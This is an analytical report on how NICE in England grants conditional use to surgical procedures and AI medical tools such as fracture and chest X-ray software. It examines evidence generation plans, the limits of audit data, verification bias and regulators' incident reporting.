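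In July 2018 the NHS paused most vaginal mesh surgery, including mesh tapes for urinary incontinence, at the request of Baroness Cumberlege's review. The review's report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), describes women who said that surgeons had not properly explained the risks or alternatives, and that doctors had dismissed their pain when they came back. The review accepted that mesh surgery goes well for many women, but it found no reliable figure for how many women had suffered complications, because nobody had kept a complete record of who had received mesh and what had happened to them.

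The review covered far more than the procedure that NICE had put under special arrangements. Many of the women had received tapes for incontinence, which NICE had accepted as a routine treatment. Their experience is not evidence that special arrangements failed, but it suggests that routine approval protected patients no better than special arrangements did.

### Failures of the rule and failures to follow it

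NICE can argue that its 2008 recommendation was cautious because it identified the risk of serious complications and told surgeons to discuss the uncertainty with each woman. NICE also tightened the guidance after a randomised trial. Surgeons can point out that the ordinary operation can also fail, that a second repair is often harder than the first, and that some women who did well with mesh now have fewer options. They were also acting within national guidance.

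NICE asked surgeons to tell women with a prolapse that the long-term results of mesh were uncertain, so a surgeon who did not was failing to follow the rule. The remedy is to enforce it, for example by having hospitals check a sample of patients' notes or ask patients what they understood. Special arrangements included no such check, and relied on the surgeon who wanted to do the operation to explain why the patient might refuse it.

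The numbers are missing mostly because the rule itself was flawed. Even if every hospital had audited its own cases, the results might not have been combined, and the audits would still have missed women who went elsewhere with their complications. The national record of implants, which the NHS set up after the Cumberlege review, should reduce this gap in the data.

In the filter case, there is almost no sign that hospitals broke the conditions, although nobody has published a check on whether they told their governance leads or entered every patient in the registry. The one clear fault is the out-of-date wording of the guidance itself, and perfect compliance with the 2019 conditions would not have changed it any sooner.

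### How special arrangements end

Conditional use of a procedure has no end date, unlike conditional use of a product. A recommendation lasts until the committee replaces it, which requires someone to produce better evidence, NICE to decide that the evidence justifies a review, and the committee to find time for one.

Some procedures do move out of special arrangements. NICE recommended TAVI itself under standard arrangements in 2017 for patients with a narrowed valve. For patients with a leaking valve, NICE said in 2025 that doctors can use TAVI during the evidence generation period if surgery is unsuitable or high-risk, but only in research if the patient could safely have surgery. A committee can therefore tighten or relax the conditions for one group of patients before it has an answer for all of them.

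Most procedures under special arrangements never get a large trial, but the filter and the mesh both did. If nobody had funded those trials, the committee would have had no strong reason to change either recommendation. Local audits would have kept showing few strokes with the filter and apparently successful repairs with the mesh, and conditional use could have continued indefinitely.

An end date would not produce evidence by itself, and a badly chosen one could make things worse. If NICE had set a three-year limit on the filter in 2019, the committee would have met in 2022, just as PROTECTED TAVR raised hopes that the filter could prevent disabling strokes, which the British trial later did not bear out. A review tied to the British trial would have worked better. NICE could not have named that trial, BHF PROTECT-TAVI, in 2019, because the researchers did not register it until June 2020,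 according to ISRCTN's *The role of cerebral embolic protection in preventing strokes* (2020). But it could have added a note to the guidance then, promising that the committee would meet within a set number of months of the results. It could also have posted a short notice in April 2025 telling doctors and patients what the trial had found, without waiting for the committee to decide what to recommend.

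The review date matters more for an implant, because each year of delay adds people who cannot easily have the device removed. The mesh committee knew in 2008 that it lacked long-term data. It could have set a deadline for supplying them and restricted the procedure to research if nobody met it. That would have made those who wanted to keep using mesh responsible for producing the evidence. NICE's arrangements instead let surgeons continue without the data, and women bore the consequences of the delay.

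## How NICE already applies conditional use to AI tools

When NICE allowed vaginal mesh under special arrangements in 2008, it set no deadline for the long-term data its committee lacked. It now sets deadlines for evidence on products. Since 2022 NICE has run early-use assessments, which are rapid evaluations of promising devices, tests, apps and AI software. An assessment can end in conditional use, with the manufacturer responsible for supplying the missing evidence by a fixed date.

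### From topic to recommendation

Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *NICE's early value assessment*. They work for PenTAG, a University of Exeter group that reviews evidence for NICE, and had written the reports for five assessments. NHS England and others propose topics, and a NICE board chooses among them. The chosen products, such as digital additions to existing talking therapies, typically carry little risk.

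An assessment takes about six months if the committee needs only one meeting. The outside reviewers have seven weeks to draft their report, which may cover one product or as many as 14 competing ones. NICE therefore lets them leave out parts of a full systematic review and, where nobody has measured a tool's effect on patients, rely on intermediate outcomes such as how accurately it reads scans. If no study fits the question, they can use evidence from a different group of patients or a different setting.

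The committee then works through four questions, which NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out:

1. Could the product plausibly meet the need that NICE has identified?
2. Could it plausibly offer value for money?
3. Can the NHS manage the clinical, financial and organisational risks of using it now?
4. Should the NHS use it while the company collects more evidence?

"Plausibly" is a low standard, so a product can pass the first two tests with a few imperfect studies and a rough economic model. Much of the protection for patients therefore has to come from the third test. The committee might call for special safety monitoring or specify how staff should use the product. It might also look for a different way of charging, so that hospitals don't pay a large sum up front for something they may have to stop using.

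On the fourth question, NICE's rules follow much of the York economists' reasoning about approval with research. The committee needs more confidence in a product's value if hospitals could not recover the cost of adopting it. It also considers whether ongoing studies will settle the matter whatever NICE recommends, and whether a recommendation could affect them.

The committee can recommend conditional use, more research, or no use at all. Under conditional use, hospitals can pay for the product from core NHS funds. If the committee recommends more research, the money has to come from the company, a research grant or another source outside the core budget. The committee judges each product separately unless it decides that data on one also applies to another, so a single assessment can recommend conditional use for some competing products but not others.

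### What the company has to do

Before the committee first meets, NICE staff check whether the company could realistically collect the missing evidence. They look at how many new studies this would take, how complex the studies would be, and whether suitable data and funding exist. The company should be able to collect the evidence within three years of the guidance being published, and NICE allows longer only in exceptional circumstances.

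Once the committee has listed the uncertainties, NICE writes an evidence generation plan. The plan separates essential evidence, which NICE needs for its next decision, from supportive evidence, which would help. It suggests suitable kinds of study but leaves the detailed design to the company. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures* says good randomised trials are the preferred way to compare treatment effects, if they can fill the evidence gaps. Lovell and colleagues found that most plans rely on data from routine care instead.

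The company has to find the money, choose the hospitals, and make sure someone collects and analyses the data. It must also monitor safety, report concerns to the MHRA and NICE, and tell NICE if the product changes enough to affect the evidence. NICE may point the company towards funders and research partners.

NICE contacts the company six months after publication to confirm that it has started. At 12 months NICE can ask for a summary of progress, and from then on the company reports on its data collection every year. NICE can withdraw or change a recommendation at any stage. Its listed reasons include:

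- the product is not available to the NHS;
- the company asks to withdraw, or NICE cannot contact it;
- there are significant safety or regulatory concerns;
- the company is not taking part in evidence generation;
- the evidence will not resolve the essential uncertainties.

The last of these reasons could be the most useful, because it lets NICE act on a badly designed study before the period ends.

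### How the rules differ from special arrangements

| | Special arrangements for a procedure | Conditional use of a product |
|---|---|---|
| What NICE judges | The procedure, whichever device the surgeon uses | Each named product |
| Cost | Ignored | The product must plausibly be good value |
| Who supplies the evidence | Clinicians and hospitals | The company |
| What they collect | Audit or research data, sometimes for a named register | Data on the uncertainties in the evidence generation plan |
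| Time limit | None | Usually three years at most to collect the evidence |
| Local approval | The clinician informs the governance lead | General advice to review, authorise and monitor new devices |
| What patients hear | That safety and efficacy are uncertain | No standing rule |
| If no evidence arrives | The recommendation stands until NICE reviews it | NICE can withdraw the recommendation |

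The division is not absolute, since NICE can assess a procedure in HealthTech guidance when it needs to consider cost.

The main weakness of special arrangements is that hundreds of surgeons may each audit their own cases while nobody combines the results, because no one owns an operation. Making the company responsible for the evidence fixes this, since a manufacturer has a commercial reason to produce it.

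The manufacturer also has a reason to produce favourable evidence. When NICE consulted on its fracture guidance, one respondent said that industry-sponsored studies reported better results than others and asked for an evaluation not funded by industry. In *Consultation comments and responses*, NICE replied that more research on accuracy is needed, but did not address who should pay for it. NICE is stricter about registers of procedures, where it looks for independent oversight and no commercial control of the data. In an early-use assessment, the company picks the hospitals and arranges the analysis, working with experts in research and analysis "when necessary".

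The two schemes also differ in what hospitals have to do. Under special arrangements, NICE asks every clinician who performs the procedure to collect data. For a product, NICE requires that the evidence in the plan "is being generated". A company could meet that condition with a study at a few hospitals while many others use the product and record nothing. One well-run study at five hospitals may well be more useful than 50 uncoordinated audits, but the hospitals outside the study would have no organised way to notice that the product was doing badly with their own patients.

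Patients lose the most in the move from procedures to products, because early-use assessment has no equivalent to the duty to explain the uncertainty, which is central to special arrangements. In the fracture assessment, the committee thought patients should know that staff were using AI software and what part it played. That comment is in the record of the committee's discussion, outside the numbered recommendations. A hospital could follow it fully without telling patients that the evidence is still incomplete.

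### How often NICE allows conditional use

As of 19 June 2026, NICE listed 28 pieces of early-use guidance, compared with 614 on procedures. AI and digital products go through the early-use route more often than through any other. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, presented in November 2026) counted 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations, of which 28 were early-use assessments and six were unfinished. The count includes phone apps and web platforms as well as AI, and Harmala, Unwin and their co-authors all work for NICE.

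Of the 27 published evaluations, 23 (85%) recommended conditional or routine use of at least one product. In 15 of them, the essential evidence gaps included effectiveness, either because nobody had compared the product with standard care or because the studies were too short. These products therefore reach patients before their effectiveness has been established.

The 85% figure makes NICE look more lenient than it is, because an evaluation counts as favourable even if only one of its products is recommended. Wong and McArthur's *Learning While Using* reviewed the 12 early-use assessments that NICE published or updated between June 2025 and June 2026. Eleven recommended at least one product for conditional use, but only 41 of the 89 products (46%) received that recommendation. The other assessment, on AI that helps to read heart ultrasound scans in suspected heart failure, made no favourable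 recommendation.

Wong and McArthur work for OPEN Health, a consultancy with a market access practice, and a single reviewer extracted their data. They advise developers to show both that the product is promising and that the NHS can safely manage the remaining uncertainty. This fits the weight NICE's rules put on manageable risk.

Two recent drafts show how the length of the evidence period varies. In late 2025 NICE proposed four years for five AI tools that analyse video during a colonoscopy and alert the doctor to possible polyps, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer*. The committee saw clear evidence that the tools help doctors find more polyps, but did not know how far this prevents cancer. Because polyps usually take many years to become cancerous, even four years may not be long enough to find out.

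In October 2026 NICE proposed two years of conditional use for five AI tools that mark suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan said the tools' accuracy was promising but distinguished this from evidence that patients do better. He wanted to know whether the tools reduce unnecessary biopsies and avoid finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Two years may be long enough to measure the effect on biopsies, but it is probably too short to show whether the tools reduce deaths.

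The prostate draft was also misunderstood, in a way that the new wording makes easy. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) says the five tools were recommended "following" the two-year evidence period. A reader would naturally conclude that the companies had already supplied the evidence, but the period had not yet begun.

### Four fracture tools that NICE allowed

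In urgent care, a doctor or nurse usually looks at a patient's X-ray first and decides on treatment. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer writes the definitive report, sometimes days or weeks later. Several companies sell software that marks possible fractures for the doctor or nurse. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allowed conditional use of four of these products (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) for two years from 14 January 2025.

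The committee had 16 studies, half of them on BoneView alone. In one BoneView study, emergency doctors found 61% of fractures unaided and 74% with the software. In similar studies, detection rose from 74% to 83% with RBfracture and from 79% to 94% with Rayvolve. None of the key studies found that readers raised more false alarms with the software.

The gains in practice are probably smaller than these. According to figures NICE cites, doctors miss or diagnose late 3% to 10% of fractures in practice. If they miss at most ten fractures in a hundred, software cannot help them find 13 more. The readers in the studies may have missed more because they usually saw the image without the patient or the notes. Most of the studies used old X-rays, and none took place in UK urgent care. A clinical expert also told the committee that some studies used the software's own output to decide whether a fracture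 was present, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

The economic case was just as tentative. Two companies gave no price, so the assessors assumed £1 per scan. On that assumption, three of the four products seemed good value, but most of the confidence intervals included zero benefit. Rayvolve came out worse than unaided staff because one study found that it raised many false alarms. Its manufacturer objected that the study had used an outdated version. The committee looked at a second study with better results and decided that Rayvolve, too, could be good value.

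Experts estimated that connecting the software to a hospital's systems would cost between £1,200 and £120,000. At the assumed price, a department that takes 20,000 X-rays a year would pay £40,000 for two years of scans, a third of the highest connection estimate. Adding a £50,000 set-up cost to the assessors' model made no significant difference to the results, even when they spread the cost over only one year.

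The evidence was weak, so the committee relied on the safeguards around the software. It judged the clinical risk to be low because staff still make the treatment decisions and a radiologist or radiographer writes the definitive report, which should catch fractures that both the first reader and the software miss. Regulations on medical X-rays also require a trained person to evaluate every image.

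NICE also advised hospitals to have a clear protocol for when the software and the clinician disagree. It said staff can guard against relying too much on the software by reading the X-ray before they look at its answer. It also advised hospitals to consider, when they negotiate contracts, that the recommendation may change after two years. This matters a good deal because a hospital with a five-year contract would be reluctant to stop using the software after two.

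NICE restricted a fifth product, qMSK, to research. It would have done the same job as the other four, with the same check by a radiologist afterwards, but the assessors found no study that compared staff with and without it. The radiologist's check was therefore not enough by itself, and the company also needed some direct evidence that its product helped.

### Thirteen chest X-ray tools that NICE held back

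In 2023 NICE assessed 13 products that analyse chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer in adults referred by their family doctors. It restricted all of them to research, which put them in the same position as qMSK. NICE thought the software promising, and there was a need for faster reports, which could bring earlier diagnosis. But it had no evidence on how accurately clinicians read these patients' X-rays with the software compared with without it.

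The risks were also harder to manage. An urgent care X-ray gets a second, expert reading whether or not the hospital uses AI. The chest X-ray software assists the radiologist or radiographer who writes the report, so if the software and that person both miss a cancer, there may be no later reader to catch it. A patient with a missed fracture is usually in pain and may come back within weeks, whereas an early lung cancer can grow for months before the patient notices anything. False alarms can also lead to CT scans, and NICE warned that extra scans could overburden CT services.

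The committee also could not tell whether the software was plausibly good value. The assessors of the fracture tools produced a working economic model, but for chest X-rays, according to Lovell and colleagues, the assessors only specified what a model would look like.

The restriction had a large exception. Hospitals that already used such software on these patients could keep using it if a clinician also reviewed each X-ray and the hospital had "an appropriate evaluation framework". The recommendation does not define this framework. NICE also says that the software should not be used for clinical decision making until more evidence is available. This is hard to reconcile with the exception, because a radiologist who looks at the software's output while deciding what to report is using it to make a clinical decision.

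There are sensible reasons for the exception. Removing the software would have cost hospitals money and disrupted their work, and their records might help to answer the question. But the exception let early adopters keep using the software conditionally, with no time limit and no company responsible for the evidence. It also rewarded hospitals for installing the software before NICE had assessed it.

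### Will the evidence be good enough?

Lovell and colleagues support the idea of early-use assessment, but they doubt that companies will deliver the evidence NICE needs. They counted 21 assessments by May 2025, 19 of which had led to evidence generation. They found no agreed quality standards for the data. They argue that a company that collects poor data faces no clear consequence beyond a greater risk of a negative recommendation at the end.

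NICE has recommended some medicines on condition that companies collect more data. Lovell and colleagues cite widespread failure to comply with these agreements, and some of the data never addressed the main uncertainties. They expect devices and software to be at least as difficult, because reporting standards for device studies have generally been low.

NICE's current manual, which came into use after that count, addresses part of this criticism. It gives dates for the checks, lists grounds for withdrawal and refers companies to NICE's frameworks on evidence from routine care. But a company only has to "consider" those frameworks, and the early checks are light. At six months NICE asks for confirmation that work has begun. At 12 months it can ask for a summary, and the company will "ideally" share its study protocol. The fracture tools have a two-year evidence period, so NICE could be halfway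 through it without having seen the protocol, and a company that then had to start again would have only a year left.

NICE has also been inconsistent about the penalty for companies that do not meet the conditions. Its fracture guidance says that NICE "may" withdraw the recommendation, while the accompanying plan says that it "will".

The York economists doubted in 2011 that NICE could carry out such a threat, but the threat is more believable here. NICE has told hospitals from the start that permission depends on evidence, and has warned them about long contracts. Where several products do the same job, NICE can withdraw one without leaving patients worse off, because the hospital can switch to a competitor whose manufacturer did produce the evidence. It would be much harder to withdraw all four fracture tools at once from departments that had reorganised around them.

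Paying for the studies is a separate problem. Lovell and colleagues report that a single round of public grants had supported seven projects, with no further rounds confirmed. Many of the products come from small firms, and a good product could lose its recommendation because its maker could not afford the study, while a larger competitor's worse product might stay recommended.

Their most general objection is about who bears the risk. If the NHS waits for firm evidence, the company bears the cost of waiting, although patients also lose if the product works. If the NHS adopts early, it spends money on a product that may be poor value, and other patients go without the care that money would have bought. Hospitals cannot recover what they spend on training and connecting new software, and removing it may cost more still.

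A tool that poses little risk to each patient can still harm many people if it is widely used. A cancer drug that seriously harms one patient in 20 would seriously harm 50 people if 1,000 took it. Software that seriously harms one patient in 20,000 would harm as many if hospitals used it on a million patients. NICE's committees judged the fracture tools mainly by the risk to each patient, and the recommendation does not limit how many hospitals can install them.

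Lovell and colleagues want NICE to set quality standards and agreed timelines for data collection. They also suggest calculating the value of further research before asking for it, including the cost of reversing a decision, which NICE does not require. Their group earns money from these assessments, so it has some interest in more thorough ones, but it also has an interest in staying on good terms with NICE, which makes its criticism more persuasive.

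### The re-evaluations expected in 2026

When Lovell and colleagues wrote, no early-use assessment had completed its evidence collection. They expected the first re-evaluations in 2026, since the usual period is three years.

Progress has been slow. In March 2026, NICE's *Awaiting development* list of topics on which work had not begun included the fracture tools and AI software that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy. It also included a portable heart monitor and a genetic test for newborn babies, both of which had been through early-use assessment. All four appear to be re-evaluations, and none was on the list of topics in development that NICE published on 19 June 2026.

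The Genedrive kit, a genetic test that identifies babies who could lose their hearing from certain antibiotics, has the clearest timetable. It was one of the first products to go through the scheme, although it is not AI. NICE recommended conditional use on 30 March 2023, and that recommendation was still in place in May 2026.

According to a statement from the manufacturer, genedrive (*Consultation to inform NHS England commercial strategy for rapid MT-RNR1 testing*, 2026), 14 hospitals were using the kit in a publicly funded evidence programme due to finish by July 2026. Those hospitals admit about a tenth of the UK babies who need neonatal intensive care. The company expected NICE's final guidance in about July 2027, more than four years after the original recommendation. Meanwhile, the hospitals would prepare business cases so they could move quickly to routine use.

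NICE's general rule allows conditional use only while the evidence in the plan is being generated. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent hospitals from using the test for a year after the programme ends. Few people would want that, since the company estimates that the test has saved more than 30 babies from lifelong hearing loss. In practice, the time limit applies to collecting the evidence, and hospitals can keep using the product until NICE decides.

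The fracture tools will soon reach the same point. NICE has renumbered their guidance without changing the recommendations, so the two years still end in January 2027. The companies should then submit their evidence for NICE to review, but the recommendations do not require hospitals to stop using the software on that date. If the review takes a year, as genedrive expects for its test, hospitals will have used the tools for a year beyond the two-year period.

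This is still better than the open-ended arrangement for stroke filters, because the companies know when their evidence is due and NICE has grounds to withdraw the recommendation if they have nothing to submit. But a tool that only a few departments were trying in 2025 could be in most of them by the time NICE decides, and would then be much harder to remove.

### A national route to routine use

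Early-use guidance allows hospitals to buy a product from core funds but does not oblige them to, so even a company with good evidence has had to sell its software one hospital at a time. The National HealthTech Access Programme (NHAP) changes this for a few products. Clinical Services Journal's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme* describes how NICE is extending its technology appraisals from medicines to devices, tests and digital tools. The NHS will reimburse the products that succeed and make them available throughout the service.

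Technology appraisals are a much stronger form of recommendation, because hospitals have to comply with them. One of the first two topics is AI that examines tissue samples for breast and prostate cancer. By June 2026 NICE had opened a separate appraisal for each cancer.

The prospect of NHS-wide reimbursement could strengthen the early-use scheme by giving companies a good reason to finish their studies. But the programme will take only a few products, so most companies with a conditional recommendation cannot count on being reimbursed this way.

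Ministers have also referred the chest X-ray software to NICE for the programme, subject to further evidence. If that evidence is favourable, the software could go from research-only use to funding in every hospital without a period of conditional use. An appraisal would then have to be right the first time, because no hospitals would be left for comparison.

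## Why audit data are harder to collect for AI tools

NICE lets hospitals use some AI tools on the understanding that companies will gather the missing evidence, mostly from ordinary care. One part of this work, counting cases, should be easier than it is for surgery, where registers often lack a reliable total. Software can log every image it receives, with the time, the result and the version that produced it.

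*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the LungIMPACT trial, which drew its data electronically from the existing records of five NHS trusts. The trial covered 97,731 chest X-rays in under 18 months, of which 93,326 were usable.

A log must also count the images the software could not read. NICE's committee worried that chest X-ray software might reject poor-quality images, which are more common in people with scoliosis or severe obesity. If the log omits rejected images, the software will appear to work for all patients.

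Even a perfect log records only the software's output. To know whether that output was right, the hospital needs a confirmed outcome, such as a CT result or a later diagnosis, and it usually has one only for patients someone suspected were ill.

### The patients nobody scans

Suppose family doctors send 10,000 patients to a hospital for chest X-rays, and 100 of them have lung cancer. A radiologist reads the X-rays with the help of software and sends 580 patients for a CT scan. The rest go home with a normal result.

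| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and scanned | 80 | 500 | 580 |
| Not flagged, not scanned | 20 | 9,400 | 9,420 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hospital can fill in the first row but only the total of the second, because it doesn't know how many unflagged patients have cancer. It can calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have cancer (80 out of 580, or 14%). It cannot calculate the sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers that the reading caught (the true figure is 80%). An audit of the scanned patients would find no missed cancers, because every patient in it had been flagged.

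A much worse department could produce the same audit results. If it flagged 290 patients and 40 of them had cancer, its positive predictive value would also be 14%, and its audit would also show no missed cancers, even though it had missed 60. The only clue would be its lower detection rate of four cancers per 1,000 X-rays instead of eight, which it could attribute to having healthier patients.

The hospital would learn very little about the tool's sensitivity by having a second radiologist recheck a random 5% of the unflagged images. The sample would contain 471 images and, on average, one of the 20 missed cancers. There is a 36% chance that it would contain none, and the hospital would then conclude that the tool's sensitivity was 100%. If the sample contained two, the hospital would estimate that the tool had missed 40 cancers and put its sensitivity at 67%. The check would take about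 16 hours at two minutes an image.

Twenty such hospitals could pool their samples. Together they would recheck 9,420 images, find about 20 missed cancers and estimate their joint sensitivity at between 72% and 87%. That estimate would be accurate enough to be useful, but the work would take over 300 hours of reading and require a common protocol, and the result would not measure any one hospital's sensitivity. Hospitals could learn more from the same effort by rechecking a larger share of the images that the software scored just below its threshold, as long as they also sampled the rest and weighted the results accordingly.

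These figures assume that the second reader spots every cancer the first one missed, but X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led LungIMPACT. Expert reviewers in that trial rechecked 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the written report had disagreed. They saw nothing that needed action in 21,511, yet 57 lung cancers were later diagnosed in that group. CT scans would be a better check, but few hospitals would scan hundreds of apparently healthy people, and expose them to radiation, to audit a program.

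### Cancers that turn up later or elsewhere

The other way to find the missed cancers is to wait, because most patients with an undetected lung cancer eventually become ill enough for a doctor to diagnose it, perhaps in an emergency department or at a different hospital. Record linkage, which matches the list of X-rayed patients against cancer records, would then find most of the 20 in the example.

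Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer in LungIMPACT, 33 had an X-ray that was normal according to both the software and the written report. Half of these 33 waited 177 days or more for their diagnosis. The true number of missed cancers is probably higher, because follow-up ended on 5 June 2025, only 156 days after the last X-rays, and some cancers missed in the final months would not yet have been diagnosed.

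Waiting longer creates a different difficulty, because a cancer diagnosed two years after an X-ray may not have been visible on it. The choice of follow-up period can also change the result. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google program on the mammograms of 115,973 women in five NHS screening services. The program's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers, many of them from Google, counted only the cancers that the services had found at that screening, but 54% when they also counted cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months.

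The first figure has the same flaw as the hospital's audit, because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed. The second is strict, because it counts some tumours that may have been too small to see. But the first human reader's sensitivity over the same 39 months was 44%, so the program did better than that reader. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the follow-up period and a human reader's sensitivity over the same period.

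Linkage also depends on complete records. Kelly and colleagues found that the screening services' own databases could lack cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, and they had to add known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate. A hospital relying on its own database would have failed to count some of the cancers it had missed at screening.

### Errors that belong to the software and the reader together

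An investigator can often examine a faulty device that a surgeon has used, but it is much harder to say what went wrong when a radiologist and a program both miss a cancer. The radiologist might have seen the tumour if the program had not classified the X-ray as normal, or might have missed it anyway. The following table divides the 558 LungIMPACT patients by what the software and the person who wrote the report found.

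| Software | Written report | Patients | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

Some of the 53 patients might have had an earlier diagnosis if the readers had acted on the software's findings, and the researchers want to study this group further. But "abnormal" here means any abnormality, including an enlarged heart, so the software had not necessarily marked the cancer. It also raised many false alarms. Among the X-rays that went to expert review, the reviewers agreed with 1,306 of the software's marks for a lung nodule and rejected 5,783, so a reader who dismissed such a mark was usually right.

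The table cannot show how well the readers or the software would have done alone, because the readers could see the software's marks when they wrote their reports. Woznitza and colleagues say they cannot tell what a person would have found unaided. Testing the software by itself doesn't solve the problem either. NICE's committee gave little weight to studies that compared software alone with a radiologist alone, because none of the chest X-ray products it assessed was approved to make a diagnosis without a clinician. For most purposes a hospital should judge the software and the reader together, and compare their results with those of readers without software.

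The joint results of clinician and software can change even if the software does not. Clinicians may over-rely on the software, accepting its answers without checking them properly. The committee saw this risk in software that identifies normal X-rays, since a clinician who expects an image to be normal may be less likely to notice an abnormality. Woznitza and colleagues also describe the opposite risk, that after too many false alarms readers may stop trusting the software and ignore its correct warnings.

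An ordinary audit could record over-reliance as success. Suppose a radiologist and a program would each find 80 of 100 cancers alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the radiologist reads every image carefully and the hospital scans anyone either of them flags, together they will find 96 cancers but often disagree. If the radiologist simply accepts the program's answers, they will find 80 and never disagree, so an audit that measured agreement would give this second arrangement a perfect score.

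To detect over-reliance, a hospital could have readers record their own opinion before they see the software's answer. It could also hide the answer on a random sample of images, or add test images that the software is known to get wrong. All three methods take up staff time, which the software was supposed to save, and the test images must never get into a real patient's record.

### Free text and small groups of patients

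Whether a patient has lung cancer is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet, but there is no single right answer for a program that drafts a clinic letter or suggests a treatment plan. Two doctors could write quite different but acceptable letters about the same consultation, and a fluent letter could leave out the one symptom that mattered.

A hospital therefore has to pay people to judge the text. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes comparing each of 300 drafts with the original notes, the work takes 100 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. If they find no serious errors, the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce at least one error in 300 drafts about 95% of the time. But a busy program could write 300 letters in a day, and even a 0.5% rate would put serious errors in more than one of them on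 average.

Counting how often doctors edit the drafts would take less work, but it would not show whether a doctor left a draft alone because it was good or because there was no time to read it.

The performance of any kind of tool is hard to measure in small groups of patients. A program may work well on average but badly for people with a particular condition or background. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison in breast screening needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their study was large, but it included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, too few for a firm conclusion. In the chest X-ray example, a group that makes up 5% of patients would have about five cancers among the 10,000 X-rays. If the hospital takes that many X-rays a year, it would need 30 years to reach 150 cancers in that group.

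Only pooling data nationally can shorten this time substantially, and that requires hospitals to record the relevant characteristics in the same way. Kelly and colleagues found that NHS sites collected these data inconsistently or incompletely, and they called for better recording, particularly of ethnicity.

### Who holds the log

The hospital may not own the log of what an AI tool did. In LungIMPACT, Qure.ai's qXR program received X-rays with the patients' identities replaced by codes, analysed them on remote servers and sent back the results. With such a system, the company may have the fullest record of what its software did, but the hospital knows what happened to the patients, so an audit needs information from both.

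NICE's scheme also makes the company responsible for the analysis. LungIMPACT offers a better model, because an independent statistician analysed the results without input from the company or the investigators. A hospital can protect itself by requiring in its contract a full copy of the log, which is much harder to get once a dispute has begun, in a form it can link to patients' records. For each case, the log should include the software's output, its version and threshold, any failure to process the image, and the reader's final decision.

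The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in routine practice.

### Why incident reports do not fill the gap

Separately, regulators receive reports that a device has failed or harmed someone. Most research on such reports for AI uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

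The reports also lacked detail. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not specify whether the reporter was a health professional. Reporters had classified two events as deaths, but neither report's text gave any reason to blame the device.

Filling in the forms better would help only a little. The FDA's three report categories are malfunction, injury and death. Software that reads most scans correctly but does worse with one group of patients has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, and no single case would reveal the pattern. Someone also has to suspect the software before reporting it. When a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer six months after an X-ray was read as normal, the diagnosing doctor may not know that software had read the image.

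The database also does not record how often each device is used. Babic and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the two products with the most reports are unsafe, since their makers may report more diligently. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a surgical navigation system about which the FDA had received eight reports in roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The rise deserves investigation, but all the reports are unconfirmed, and nobody can calculate a rate without usage figures.

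An earlier study, *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and Coiera, 2023), found that mammography accounted for 69% of reports on devices that use machine learning, and that most of the events were near misses. Reports of near misses are worth continuing to collect because they can reveal a recurring fault before it hurts anyone.

A lack of reported problems is weak evidence that an AI device is safe. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries, including the UK. The search found no reports or notices for 826 of them, yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, just over half of the 43 recalls in the study. The researchers matched devices by name and may have missed some reports, but a hospital that relied on these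 sources would have had no warning for roughly half of the devices that manufacturers later recalled. The most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, which suggests that software and its users should be assessed together.

### What NICE asks chest X-ray companies to measure

When NICE restricted chest X-ray software to research in 2023, it also set out the evidence it would need to reconsider. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* lists three kinds of evidence as essential: the effect on referrals for CT scans, the time to each step in diagnosis, and accuracy, including how often the software fails. Evidence on patients whose X-rays are hard to interpret, such as those with scoliosis, obesity or chronic lung disease, is only supportive, so a company could get a recommendation without it.

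| What the plan asks for | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|
| Number and share of patients referred for CT | Whether extra scans find cancers or only false alarms |
| Time from X-ray to report, CT result and diagnosis | Whether the software or some other change saved the time |
| Share of abnormal X-rays that CT confirms | Every cancer in patients who had no CT |
| Cancers missed at first and diagnosed later | Those that come to light after the study ends |
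| Agreement between software and clinician | Over-reliance |
| Technical failures and rejected images | Little, if the log is complete |

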